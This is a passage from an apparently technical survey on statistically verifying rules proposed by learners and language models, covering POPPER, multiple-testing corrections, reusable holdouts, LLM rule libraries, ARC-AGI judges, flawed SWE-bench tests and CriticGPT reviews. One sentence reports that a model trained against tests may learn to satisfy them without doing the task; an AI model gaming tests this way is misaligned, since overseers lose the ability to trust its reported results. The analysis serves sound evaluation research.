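The guarantee also requires each experiment's null hypothesis to be true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. Round 2 may break this condition, because two genes can be active in the same tissues simply because both matter to immune cells, even if neither regulates the other. The experiment would then find a real correlation that isn't evidence of regulation. Without the factor of 5.33 from round 2, the final product would be about 5.8, and POPPER would not have accepted the hypothesis.

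POPPER uses a language model to rate how closely each proposed experiment follows from the main hypothesis, and discards those with low ratings. Three of the researchers checked 90 proposals and rated 77% as following strongly, while the model gave that rating to 85%.

To measure false acceptances, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their data sets so that any real relationships disappeared. They used 86 true hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, a collection covering six fields, and two sets of 20 from genetics. The table shows results for DiscoveryBench and the interleukin-2 set, averaged over five runs with a permitted risk of 10%. *Power* is the share of true hypotheses that a method accepts.

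| Method | False acceptances, DiscoveryBench | False acceptances, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| ReAct, a general-purpose agent | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

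Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, assumes that the experiments are independent and doesn't allow for stopping early. The comparison shows that both the e-values and the relevance check matter. The researchers write that POPPER's error rate stays below 10% everywhere, but its DiscoveryBench figure is 10.3%. The excess is small enough to be chance, and they count a method as successful if the limit is within one standard deviation of its result.

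Shuffling the data makes this test easier for POPPER. The activities of two immune genes no longer correlate after shuffling, so an experiment like the one in round 2 would rarely produce a false acceptance. The measured error rate therefore leaves out false acceptances caused by real but irrelevant correlations, and the rate on real data could be higher.

The guarantee also depends on the model's competence. POPPER's main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. With OpenAI's o1 it accepted 3.1% of them, but its power fell to 33.6%. The most common cause of the failures the researchers analysed, at 35.9%, was an agent misinterpreting a p-value, which the mathematics of e-values can't correct for.

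Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, all with doctorates or working towards them, also tested interleukin-2 hypotheses. Their error rates and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, but nine people are too few to show that POPPER is as good as they are. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

### Testing many candidates

POPPER's 10% limit applies to each hypothesis separately. If a language model proposes 1,000 false hypotheses, POPPER can accept 100 of them on average without exceeding that limit.

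The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. This works because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error. If each of 1,000 tests has a 0.005% risk of a false acceptance, the chance of at least one false acceptance is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction often requires fewer extra tests than people expect. If 1,000 rules are each wrong in 5% of cases, it raises the number of tests that each must pass without error from 59 to 194, which keeps the chance that any of them is accepted below 5%. In the Hoeffding example, correcting for 1,000 candidates raises the number of tests from about 1,665 to about 5,500.

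Thomas and colleagues use the correction in the insulin experiment, where the verifier tests all 27 candidates on the same data instead of setting some aside. It calculates 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's original ranges, so each bound gets 1/28 of the 5% risk, or about 0.18%.

The number of tests is easy to undercount because a learner usually evaluates many more candidate rules than it proposes. Suppose a shop has sales records for 100 products and wants rules such as "customers who buy bread and butter also buy jam". There are 485,100 possible rules with two products in the condition and one in the conclusion. A program that searches all of them and reports the best 100 has in effect run 485,100 tests. If the verifier uses the same records, it has to divide the 5% by 485,100, so it can accept only rules with p-values below about one in ten million.

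Webb (2007) showed in *Discovering Significant Patterns* that standard pattern-discovery programs found many patterns in random data, and that a sound statistical test rejected many of the patterns they found in real data.

One of Webb's solutions is to test the learner's proposals on held-out data. The verifier then has to correct only for the rules the learner proposed. With 100 proposals, each has a permitted risk of 0.05%, about 5,000 times more lenient than before. But splitting the data leaves less for both the search and the test.

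The alternative is to use all the data and correct for the whole search, but this may discard many true patterns. *Layered Critical Values* reduces the loss by setting different thresholds for different parts of the search. In the shop, only 9,900 rules have a single product in the condition. If the verifier gives half of the 5% to these and half to the rules with two products, the threshold for the simpler rules becomes about 25 times more lenient than if every rule had an equal share, and the threshold for the others becomes about twice as strict. This helps if the simpler rules are more likely to be true. Angluin's formula similarly gives a larger share of the risk to early conjectures.

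### Reusing held-out data

Splitting the data protects the verifier only if the learner doesn't use its candidates' results on the held-out part to improve them. In practice, users often break this condition, for example by adjusting the settings after a "No Solution Found" result and running the algorithm again on the same data.

The test can quickly stop working, as a small example shows. Suppose the labels of 1,000 held-out cases come from coin flips, so no rule can predict new labels correctly more than half the time. The learner submits 101 rules that guess at random, and the verifier reports each one's accuracy. Most score between 47% and 53%. The learner reverses every rule that scored below 50% and combines all 101 by majority vote.

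The combined rule will score about 60% on the held-out cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the verifier would conclude with 95% confidence that the rule's true accuracy is above 56%, although it is still 50%. The score is too high because each report revealed a little about the held-out labels, and the learner used all of that information in the final rule.

Because the last rule depends on the earlier answers, the verifier would have to correct for all 2^101 combinations the learner could have ended up with, not just for the 102 tests. The Hoeffding margin would then be about 19 percentage points, so a score of 60% would not be statistically significant.

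New held-out data for every round would solve the problem, but often there isn't enough. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a more economical remedy in Science in 2015, under the title *The reusable holdout*. Their verifier compares a rule's accuracy on the learner's own data with its accuracy on the held-out data:

- If the two are close, it reports the figure from the learner's data, which reveals almost nothing new.
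- If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.

For example, if a rule scores 71% on the learner's data and 70% on the held-out data, the verifier returns 71%. If a rule scores 71% and 55%, the verifier returns a number near 55%, which shows the learner that the rule doesn't generalise. The verifier also adds noise to the threshold, so that the learner can't work out the exact held-out accuracy from which answer it gets. When the budget runs out, the user needs new held-out data.

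The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from published statistics. In the coin-flip example, the verifier would answer most of the 101 questions with figures from the learner's own data, so the learner could not reconstruct the held-out labels from the answers. The method works best when most candidates generalise well, because only candidates that generalise poorly use up the budget.

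### When the test data differ from the cases in use

These guarantees and the formula for error-free tests all assume that the test data resemble the cases the rule will be used on. In the insulin experiment, the same simulated patient supplied the data and received the new doses. A real patient's response to insulin can change with illness or exercise, and a bound calculated before the change may not hold afterward.

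Changes in who uses a rule can also invalidate a guarantee. Suppose a rule fails for 1% of people in one group and 9% in another. If the second group makes up 10% of the test data, the overall failure rate is 1.8%, and with 10,000 tests the rule easily meets a 5% limit. If that group later makes up 60% of users, the overall rate rises to 5.8%, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed.

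Stephen Giguere, Thomas and colleagues studied this problem in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), using census records and university entrance exams. They found that existing methods, which assume the training data are representative, could return unfair models once the proportions of the groups changed. With their algorithms, the user supplies the new proportions, or a range that contains them, and the algorithms test the candidate against the worst case in that range.

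The same approach works for the rule with two groups. The verifier can calculate a separate Hoeffding bound for each group, splitting the 5% risk between them. With 9,000 tests in the first group and 1,000 in the second, the upper bounds are about 2.4% and 13.3%. The verifier can then promise an overall failure rate below 5% if the second group makes up at most about 23% of users. This still assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same, which the verifier can't check without data from actual use.

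## Rules proposed by language models and tested on examples

POPPER tests a language model's hypotheses with statistical experiments. When questions have known answers, a simpler check is to count how often a rule leads to the right one. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) built a library of rules this way in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*.

One of their tasks uses CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations. A question might say that the path from Alan to Anthony runs through a daughter, her uncle and his son, and ask what Anthony is to Alan. The model answers in steps and states a rule at each one:

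1. A daughter's uncle is a brother.
2. A brother's son is a nephew.

A language model answers 2,000 training questions about how people are related, concluding in one, for example, that Anthony is Alan's nephew. A program extracts the rules from these answers and counts how many answers used each rule and how many of those were right. A rule enters a library if at least k answers used it and at least a share p of them were right. When the model later answers test questions, its prompt contains the library and an instruction to use those rules where possible.

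### One rule and two thresholds

Zhu and colleagues tried 15 combinations of two thresholds: k, for the number of answers that use a rule, and p, for the share of those answers that are right. For GPT-4 on the family puzzles, the best combination was k = 2 and p = 0.7. Suppose ten answers use the rule that a daughter's uncle is a brother, and eight of them are right. The rule enters the library because ten is more than 2 and 0.8 is more than 0.7.

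The rule may not have caused the two wrong answers. The model could have stated it correctly and then made an error in the next step, such as labelling a brother's son a cousin. The program checks only the final answer, so it counts the failure against both rules. If this happened in four of the ten answers, the good rule's share would fall to 0.6 and the program would block it, even though it was right all ten times.

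A good rule's share therefore depends on how often the model gets the other steps right. This probably explains why lower thresholds worked better for addition in unfamiliar number bases. Without a library, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 11 correctly only 53% of the time, so a threshold of 0.7 would have blocked many good rules. The best threshold for base 11 was 0.3.

A bad rule can also get credit for a right answer. Suppose the path is sister, aunt, son, and the model wrongly states that a sister's aunt is an uncle. The answer is still right, because the son of an uncle or an aunt is a cousin. Requiring two occurrences blocks a rule that led to a right answer only once, by chance, but it is a weak safeguard. Two successes out of two show, with 95% confidence, only that the rule leads to right answers at least 22% of the time. Unlike Mikheev's method, the program makes no allowance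 for small samples.

### Results with and without the library

The table shows average accuracy on test questions when the model reasons in steps after seeing a few worked examples.

| Task | Model | No library | Library from its own rules | Library from GPT-4's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations | GPT-3.5 | 21.2% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| Family relations | GPT-4 | 50.6% | 64.3% | – |
| Addition in bases 9, 11 and 16 | GPT-3.5 | 20.8% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
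| Addition in bases 9, 11 and 16 | GPT-4 | 57.4% | 78.4% | – |
| Changing lists of numbers | GPT-3.5 | 28.1% | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| Changing lists of numbers | GPT-4 | 57.4% | 76.1% | – |

To test whether the library helped only by showing the model what a rule looks like, Zhu and colleagues replaced the conclusions of GPT-4's rules with random ones. Accuracy fell to 9.9% on family relations and 23.7% on addition, far below the scores without a library, so the content of the rules matters. They also classified errors by hand and found that most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rules.

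A good rule library helps only if the model uses it. On addition, GPT-3.5 barely improved even with GPT-4's rules, because it kept using ordinary decimal arithmetic. The method also needs a model that already gets some training questions right (at least 20% in these experiments) and a task that a few hundred rules can cover.

### Revising a rule after it fails

Zhu and colleagues keep or block each rule without changing it. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, added revision. Their learner, GPT-4, receives a few examples of inputs and outputs and looks for the rule that connects them:

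1. The model proposes up to five rules.
2. A conventional program, the interpreter, applies each rule to every example. If a rule is in ordinary language, the model first translates it into Python.
3. The system selects the rule that gets the most examples right.
4. If that rule still fails on some examples, the model receives them, along with the expected outputs and the rule's outputs, and proposes new rules.

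The loop ends when a rule fits every example or after three rounds.

Suppose the rule must turn the list 2, 7, 5 into 2, the list 1, 4 into 1, and the list 6, 3, 8 into 6. The rule "take the smallest number" fits the first two examples but gives 3 for the last. After being shown this failure, the model can switch to "take the first number", which fits all three.

Qiu and colleagues tested the loop on four kinds of task. In one, the learner must work out which objects activate a machine. In the others, it must translate commands in an invented language, change lists of numbers, or transform five-by-five grids of coloured squares. The table gives the share of tasks in which GPT-4 got every new example right. In the last column, GPT-4 also does the interpreter's job, an approach known as self-refinement.

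| Task | Direct answers | One rule, no revision | Five rules, up to three rounds | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and a machine | 28.0% | 45.0% | 59.0% | 32.0% |
| Invented language | 0% | 46.0% | 85.0% | 0% |
| Lists of numbers | 39.6% | 42.4% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| Small grids | 13.8% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 9.2% |

The full loop did much better than direct answers on the first three tasks. On the grids it made little difference by this measure, and direct answers were correct on more individual examples (33.1% compared with 18.7%).

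GPT-4 was much worse at applying rules than at proposing them. When GPT-4, rather than the interpreter, applied the rules it had found for the invented language, the share of tasks it solved fell from over 80% to almost zero. Qiu and colleagues note that applying these rules takes complex, recursive steps. A checker that misapplies a rule can reject a good one or accept a bad one, which helps explain why self-refinement was worse than the full loop on all four tasks.

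### Why a perfect fit does not settle the rule

"Take the first number" fits the three lists above, but so does "take 6 if the list contains it, otherwise take the smallest number". The interpreter therefore gives both rules a perfect score, even though for the list 5, 2 the first rule gives 5 and the second gives 2.

Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often revised rules by adding exceptions. For example, it changed "remove every 2" into a rule that removes 6 if it is present and otherwise removes 2. A learner that adds an exception for each failed example will eventually fit any consistent set of examples without learning anything general. Pinker's most conservative learner had the same problem.

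Proposing more rules doesn't always help. On the invented language, GPT-4 solved 95% of the tasks when it proposed one rule per round, but 85% when it proposed five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that choosing the best-fitting rule may have favoured rules that worked less well on new examples.

Testing rules on held-out examples is a stronger check. For the lists of numbers, Zhu and colleagues used eight examples to propose rules and another eight to test them. But passing all eight tests is still weak evidence for a rule, as the Meta-DENDRAL example showed.

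Requiring a rule to fit every example also means rejecting a correct rule if an example is wrong. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted the output of one example out of eight, GPT-4 did substantially worse. Warning it that some examples might be wrong recovered only part of the loss. People also did worse with bad examples, but by a smaller proportion.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 system avoids much of this ambiguity because its teacher has access to the correct answer and can keep producing counterexamples. A loop with a fixed set of examples cannot test a rule any further once the rule fits them all.

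### When people pick the hypothesis

A person can also judge the rules before any program tests them. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Hypothesis Search* with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out what change turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

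For each of 100 puzzles, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in ordinary language. Turning one hypothesis into programs and testing them cost up to $1.50, so testing all 64 could have cost $96 per puzzle. To avoid this cost, the researchers first either had GPT-4 summarise the 64 hypotheses as eight or had a person pick a correct one, if there was one. GPT-4 then wrote eight programs for each remaining hypothesis, and the system ran them on the example pairs. If none fitted every pair, GPT-4 revised them up to three times.

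| Method | Puzzles solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives the answer directly | 17 |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without hypotheses | 23 |
| GPT-4 summarises its hypotheses | 30 |
| A person picks from GPT-4's hypotheses | 33 |
| People write the hypotheses | 45 |

The person found a correct hypothesis for only 49 puzzles, and GPT-4 turned 33 of these hypotheses into correct programs. Of the 67 failures, 51 arose because GPT-4 had not proposed a correct hypothesis, and 16 because it could not write the program. Someone who can recognise the correct hypothesis has already understood the puzzle, so this condition is more useful for locating the system's failures than for solving puzzles in practice.

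Wang and colleagues write that the 33% is on par with the result for hypotheses written by people, but their table gives 45% for those. The 12-point difference suggests that better hypotheses would help. The wording of a hypothesis also matters. For one puzzle, a person's hypothesis mentioned a "color pattern", which GPT-4 misinterpreted when writing the program. GPT-4's own hypothesis described a three-by-three coloured square and led to a correct program. A correct hypothesis can therefore fail a test that runs the program because it was translated into the wrong code.

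False acceptances were rare. In all but one case, a program that fitted all the example pairs also solved the test. This may be because a program is unlikely to reproduce every square of several grids by accident. Wang and colleagues warned that false acceptances might be more common in other tasks, and they were in the later version of ARC.

### Language models as judges

Many rules can't be run as code. In *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (2022), Yang, Dong and colleagues had a model induce rules from facts written in ordinary English. (The first author is Zonglin Yang, not the linguist Charles Yang.) For example, from descriptions of the Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews, the model should infer that a carnivorous plant probably has a structure for trapping prey.

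Their learner was GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The verifier consisted of four filters, also built from GPT-J, and a rule had to pass all of them:

- The rule does not conflict with the facts.
- It is true of the real world.
- It is more general than the facts.
- It is not trivial, such as an incomplete sentence or a repetition.

In one version, the filters received only instructions and examples in a prompt. In the other, the researchers trained them further on 546 rules that the first author labelled. The published percentages match the following counts for a test set of 200 rules.

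| Filters | Good rules passed, out of 90 | Bad rules passed, out of 110 | Share of passed rules that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 110 | 45.0% |
| Prompted | 65 | 70 | 48.1% |
| Trained | 49 | 21 | 70.0% |

The prompted filters did little better than discarding rules at random, passing 72% of the good rules and 64% of the bad ones. The trained filters blocked most of the bad rules but also nearly half of the good ones. The first author labelled the test rules too, so the figures partly measure how well the filters learned one person's judgement.

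None of the filters checks the rule against another carnivorous plant. The filter for truth relies on information already in the model, so it may reject a surprising but correct rule and accept a popular misconception.

Qiu and colleagues also got mixed results from self-refinement, even though they used GPT-4, a much stronger model than GPT-J. Checking its own rules raised the share of number-list tasks GPT-4 solved from 39.6% to 52%, but made no difference on the invented language and worsened its results on small grids. The evidence supports using a conventional program to check a rule whenever the program can apply it.

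### Judging whole solutions in 2026

Sometimes several rules fit every example, so the conventional program can't narrow them down any further. ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, has many puzzles like this and allows two guesses for each test grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to choose the guesses.

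The learner consists of three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which independently produce up to 29 candidate solutions. They produce eight from the grids as text, ten from pictures of the grids, and 11 by writing code. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the rest.

The verifier is GPT-5.2, run three times as a judge. Each judge reads all the candidates together with their reasoning, often 30,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and names a first choice, which earns two points, and a second choice, which earns one. If the judges choose A then B, A then C, and B then A, then A gets five points, B three and C one, so the system submits A and B. A judge can also combine parts of several candidates into a new answer.

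Land had tried two other kinds of judge. One scored each candidate's logic, but a candidate could be perfectly logical about the examples and still miss something new in the test grid. The other looked for ideas that many candidates shared, which favoured the majority even when it was wrong.

The system solved 72.9% of 120 puzzles that Land had not seen, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. The result comes from a single run, and with 120 puzzles the sampling error is up to about eight percentage points either way. Even so, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

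The 72.9% score was the highest on the benchmark's official leaderboard when the organisers announced it on 3 February 2026, but Land had submitted the system in mid-December. Land reports that newer single models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and that scores sometimes nearly doubled from one model to the next. The score therefore does not show what models could do by October.

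### How much the judges added

Land analysed a separate run on 120 public puzzles with 167 test grids. Land had also used these puzzles to tune the system, so the scores may be slightly too high. The table compares ways of choosing the two guesses, using Land's figures.

| Method of choosing | Grids solved, out of 167 |
|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 |
| Judges, without new answers | 127 |
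| Judges, with new answers allowed | 128 |
| A perfect choice among the candidates | 144 |

A perfect judge would have solved 24 more grids than a majority vote. The actual judges solved seven of those 24 and accounted for about 13% of the total cost. Combining candidates into a new answer solved one more grid, in a puzzle where every candidate was wrong.

In one of the seven cases, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The benchmark allows two guesses, and a vote would have used both on the wrong answers. A judge identified a basic rule that the candidates shared, which copies a pattern onto the grid, and a gap in the examples, which didn't show what happens when a copy runs over the edge. It used one guess for leaving such copies out and the other for cutting them off at the edge. This worked partly because it could submit both answers.

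Land did not test whether the judges could have chosen as well from the answers alone, without the reasoning. All three judges also saw the candidates in the same order, and models are known to favour certain positions in a prompt. GPT-5.2 did the judging and had produced 21 of the 29 candidates, so it may have favoured its own style, although judges from different models did worse in an informal trial.

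Land's results with revision differ from those of Qiu and colleagues. Land tried having one model write a hint for the next and, separately, having a model identify the objects in a grid before looking for the rule. Both methods made the candidates too similar, so Land dropped them. These results are compatible with Qiu and colleagues' findings, because their feedback came from running a rule on examples, whereas Land's hints came from a model that might already be wrong. Some of Land's candidates did come from models that revised their code after running it. Land did not compare independent and revised candidates with equal budgets, so the evidence against revision is only suggestive.

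In 17 cases a correct candidate existed but the judges didn't choose it. In one puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked the flow. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed the few that handled them correctly. In another puzzle, a key showed which colour each symbol stood for, and the test required reading the key in reverse. The first eight candidates agreed on the ordinary reading, so the system stopped early and submitted a wrong answer. The examples didn't make it clear which reading was right.

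## Test suites and human reviewers for code written by models

A program is an executable rule that gives an output for every input it can receive, including inputs nobody has tried. When a language model writes a program from a description, the model is the learner and the program is the candidate rule. The usual verifier is a *test suite*, a fixed list of inputs with checks on what the program does with each. One failed test normally blocks the program.

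*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example of a wrong program that passes the standard tests. A small model had to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Its program also rounded each number down, so it would turn the list 1.5, −2, 3 into 1, 3. Those tests contained only whole numbers, so they did not expose the error.

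Someone reading the code could have noticed the needless rounding. Like the linguist who could inspect AUTOLING's grammar, a programmer can read the rule itself, so many software teams add a human reviewer after the tests. The author of a change submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits to the project's code. If the tests pass, a colleague reads the edits, perhaps comments on them, and approves or refuses them. After approval, someone *merges* the edits into the project. (A proof would cover every input, but teams seldom have an exact statement of what the program should do.)

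### Tests that reject correct programs

The benchmark SWE-bench measures how well models fix issues in real software. Each issue comes from an open-source Python project whose developers have already resolved it. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to check its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others check that the fix has not broken anything else, so they pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards. The model's code must pass all of them.

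The developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can require things that the description never mentions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many flawed problems had passed this review.

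The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

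The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which the auditors chose because a strong model, o3, often failed them, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. If none of the other 362 problems were flawed, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The 59.4% is also not the share of correct programs that the tests reject, since some correct programs will happen to use the required name. Choosing problems this way also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because o3 would have passed those consistently.

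OpenAI also found that the benchmark no longer worked as held-out data. All the recent models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Its program may well be correct, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem.

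OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

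The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from the model guessing or remembering a requirement the task doesn't state, and others from tests that check too little.

### Wrong programs that pass

Tests that check too little were the main flaw in 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks (about 30) according to the agents, and in 9.4% (about 69) according to the engineers. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. Noticing that a test has rejected a good program is easier than thinking of a case that the test should have included.

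These figures count tasks whose tests could let an incomplete fix through, but they do not measure the share of wrong programs that pass. Measuring that share requires a stricter check to identify the wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues had one for HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, because other researchers had written many additional tests for both. They treated a program as right if it passed the extended tests, and as a false acceptance if it passed only the original ones.

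The original HumanEval tests passed 25% of the wrong programs written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers examined false acceptances by hand. One program was supposed to sort number words but dropped repeated ones, so it would turn "two one two" into "one two". Another was so slow on large inputs that it ran out of time.

The extended tests can also be wrong. On 28 MBPP tasks, they rejected every program, from every model, that had passed the original tests. Stroebl and colleagues excluded these tasks because this suggested a fault in the extended tests. They also note that if some wrong programs pass even the extended tests, the true number of false acceptances is higher than they report.

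Without the extra tests, a researcher who used the original tests both to select programs and to score them would have counted every false acceptance as a success.

### How many accepted programs are right

A user wants to know how likely an accepted program is to be right. This depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are right, and the tests pass 95% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts:

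- 100 are right, and 95 of these pass.
- 900 are wrong, and 90 of these pass.

The tests accept 185 programs, of which 95, or about 51%, are correct. The tests misclassify only one program in ten, but incorrect programs are so common that they make up nearly half of those accepted.

The table shows what happens if one of the three numbers changes.

| Attempts that are right | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Accepted programs that are right |
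|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 95% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 90% |

Catching more wrong programs or using a better model helps a great deal here, while eliminating false rejections barely helps. Tests that are adequate for a strong model can therefore be nearly useless for a weak one.

### Sampling until a program passes

A model can produce another program in seconds, so a common method is to keep sampling until one passes. In the example, 18.5% of attempts pass, so this takes between five and six attempts on average. As with AUTOLING's retries, the program that passes still has only a 51% chance of being right, the same as one that passes on the first attempt.

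Sampling helps a user who would otherwise stop after one attempt. With one attempt, the user gets a correct program that passes its tests 9.5% of the time. Unlimited attempts raise this to 51%, a limit that more computing power cannot increase. The other 49% of the time, the user gets a wrong program that has passed its tests.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that this limits what a weak model can achieve. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's programs that pass the tests, the weak model can't match it by sampling more programs. In their experiments, many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

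More sampling can lower the share of accepted programs that are correct, because some tasks are harder than others. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval with a simple model. In the 58% of tasks they call easy, 87% of its attempts are correct, compared with 13% in the other 42%. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones, so an accepted program is correct about 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one.

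For most easy tasks, the first program is accepted, so further attempts go mainly to the hard ones. The table applies these figures to 100 tasks, with attempts at each task ending once a program passes.

| Maximum attempts per task | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 11 | 84% |
| 2 | 64 | 17 | 79% |
| 5 | 70 | 25 | 73% |
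| 10 | 71 | 28 | 72% |
| No limit | 72 | 28 | 72% |

A second attempt adds about eight correct programs and six incorrect ones. Going from five attempts to ten adds fewer than two correct programs and almost three incorrect ones.

Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, the best limit is one. If it is ten times the benefit, as it might be for a security flaw, the user is better off not using the model. These figures exclude the cost of computing.

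Stroebl and colleagues analyzed programs that the models had written. They found that when a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. But false acceptances rose much more slowly for some models than for others, which made more attempts worthwhile when errors did little harm. They could not explain the difference.

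They considered false rejections a smaller problem, since the model can try again. Retrying works only if the tests accept some correct programs, and they were unsure whether tests ever reject all of them in practice. OpenAI's later audit suggests that some tests nearly do. The tests for the "get_annotation" problem reject every correct solution that doesn't happen to use that name.

The models in these experiments are now old, and a better model would have a higher ceiling. But the arithmetic implies a ceiling for any model whose tests sometimes pass wrong programs. Raising it without a better model requires new evidence about the programs that pass. For example, a system could run several of them on new inputs. Wherever two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, and a person can check that case. This resembles the search for disagreements that Weiss and colleagues used with neural networks,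 but it would miss an error that all the programs share.

Developers also use tests to train models, and a model trained against a test may learn to satisfy it without doing the task.

### Reviewers with a model's help

A human reviewer provides further evidence about whether a program is right. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the tests pass 95 right programs and 90 wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer blocks 60% of those wrong programs and 5% of the right ones. About 90 right programs and 36 wrong ones remain, so the share that are right rises from 51% to 71%. If the reviewer approves everything, the share stays at 51%.

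In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how many bugs reviewers caught in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that they knew which bugs there were to find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers compared these reviewers with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they had trained to criticise code.

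Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. When contractors compared reviews without knowing who had written them, they preferred the models' reviews to people's more than 80% of the time. For code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred the models' reviews 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge of the software, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

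The method of choosing bugs put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers asked the contractors who inserted the bugs to check that a model critic missed each one at least once in three tries. On the other hand, the code was short, and inserted bugs differ from the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues also say that some people could surely have outperformed the models.

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews missed fewer serious problems than those of contractors working alone, and were about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors.

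A model that lists more possible problems will catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The researchers could shift this balance by adjusting the length of CriticGPT's reviews, but they did not know which balance was best. They described the rate of false alarms as still "quite high".

They measured this rate on code with known bugs, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT would object to code with nothing wrong. A second experiment gives some indication, though most of the material was not code. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another contractor checked the answer with the help of CriticGPT's review. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In the rest, the reported problem was minor or not real.

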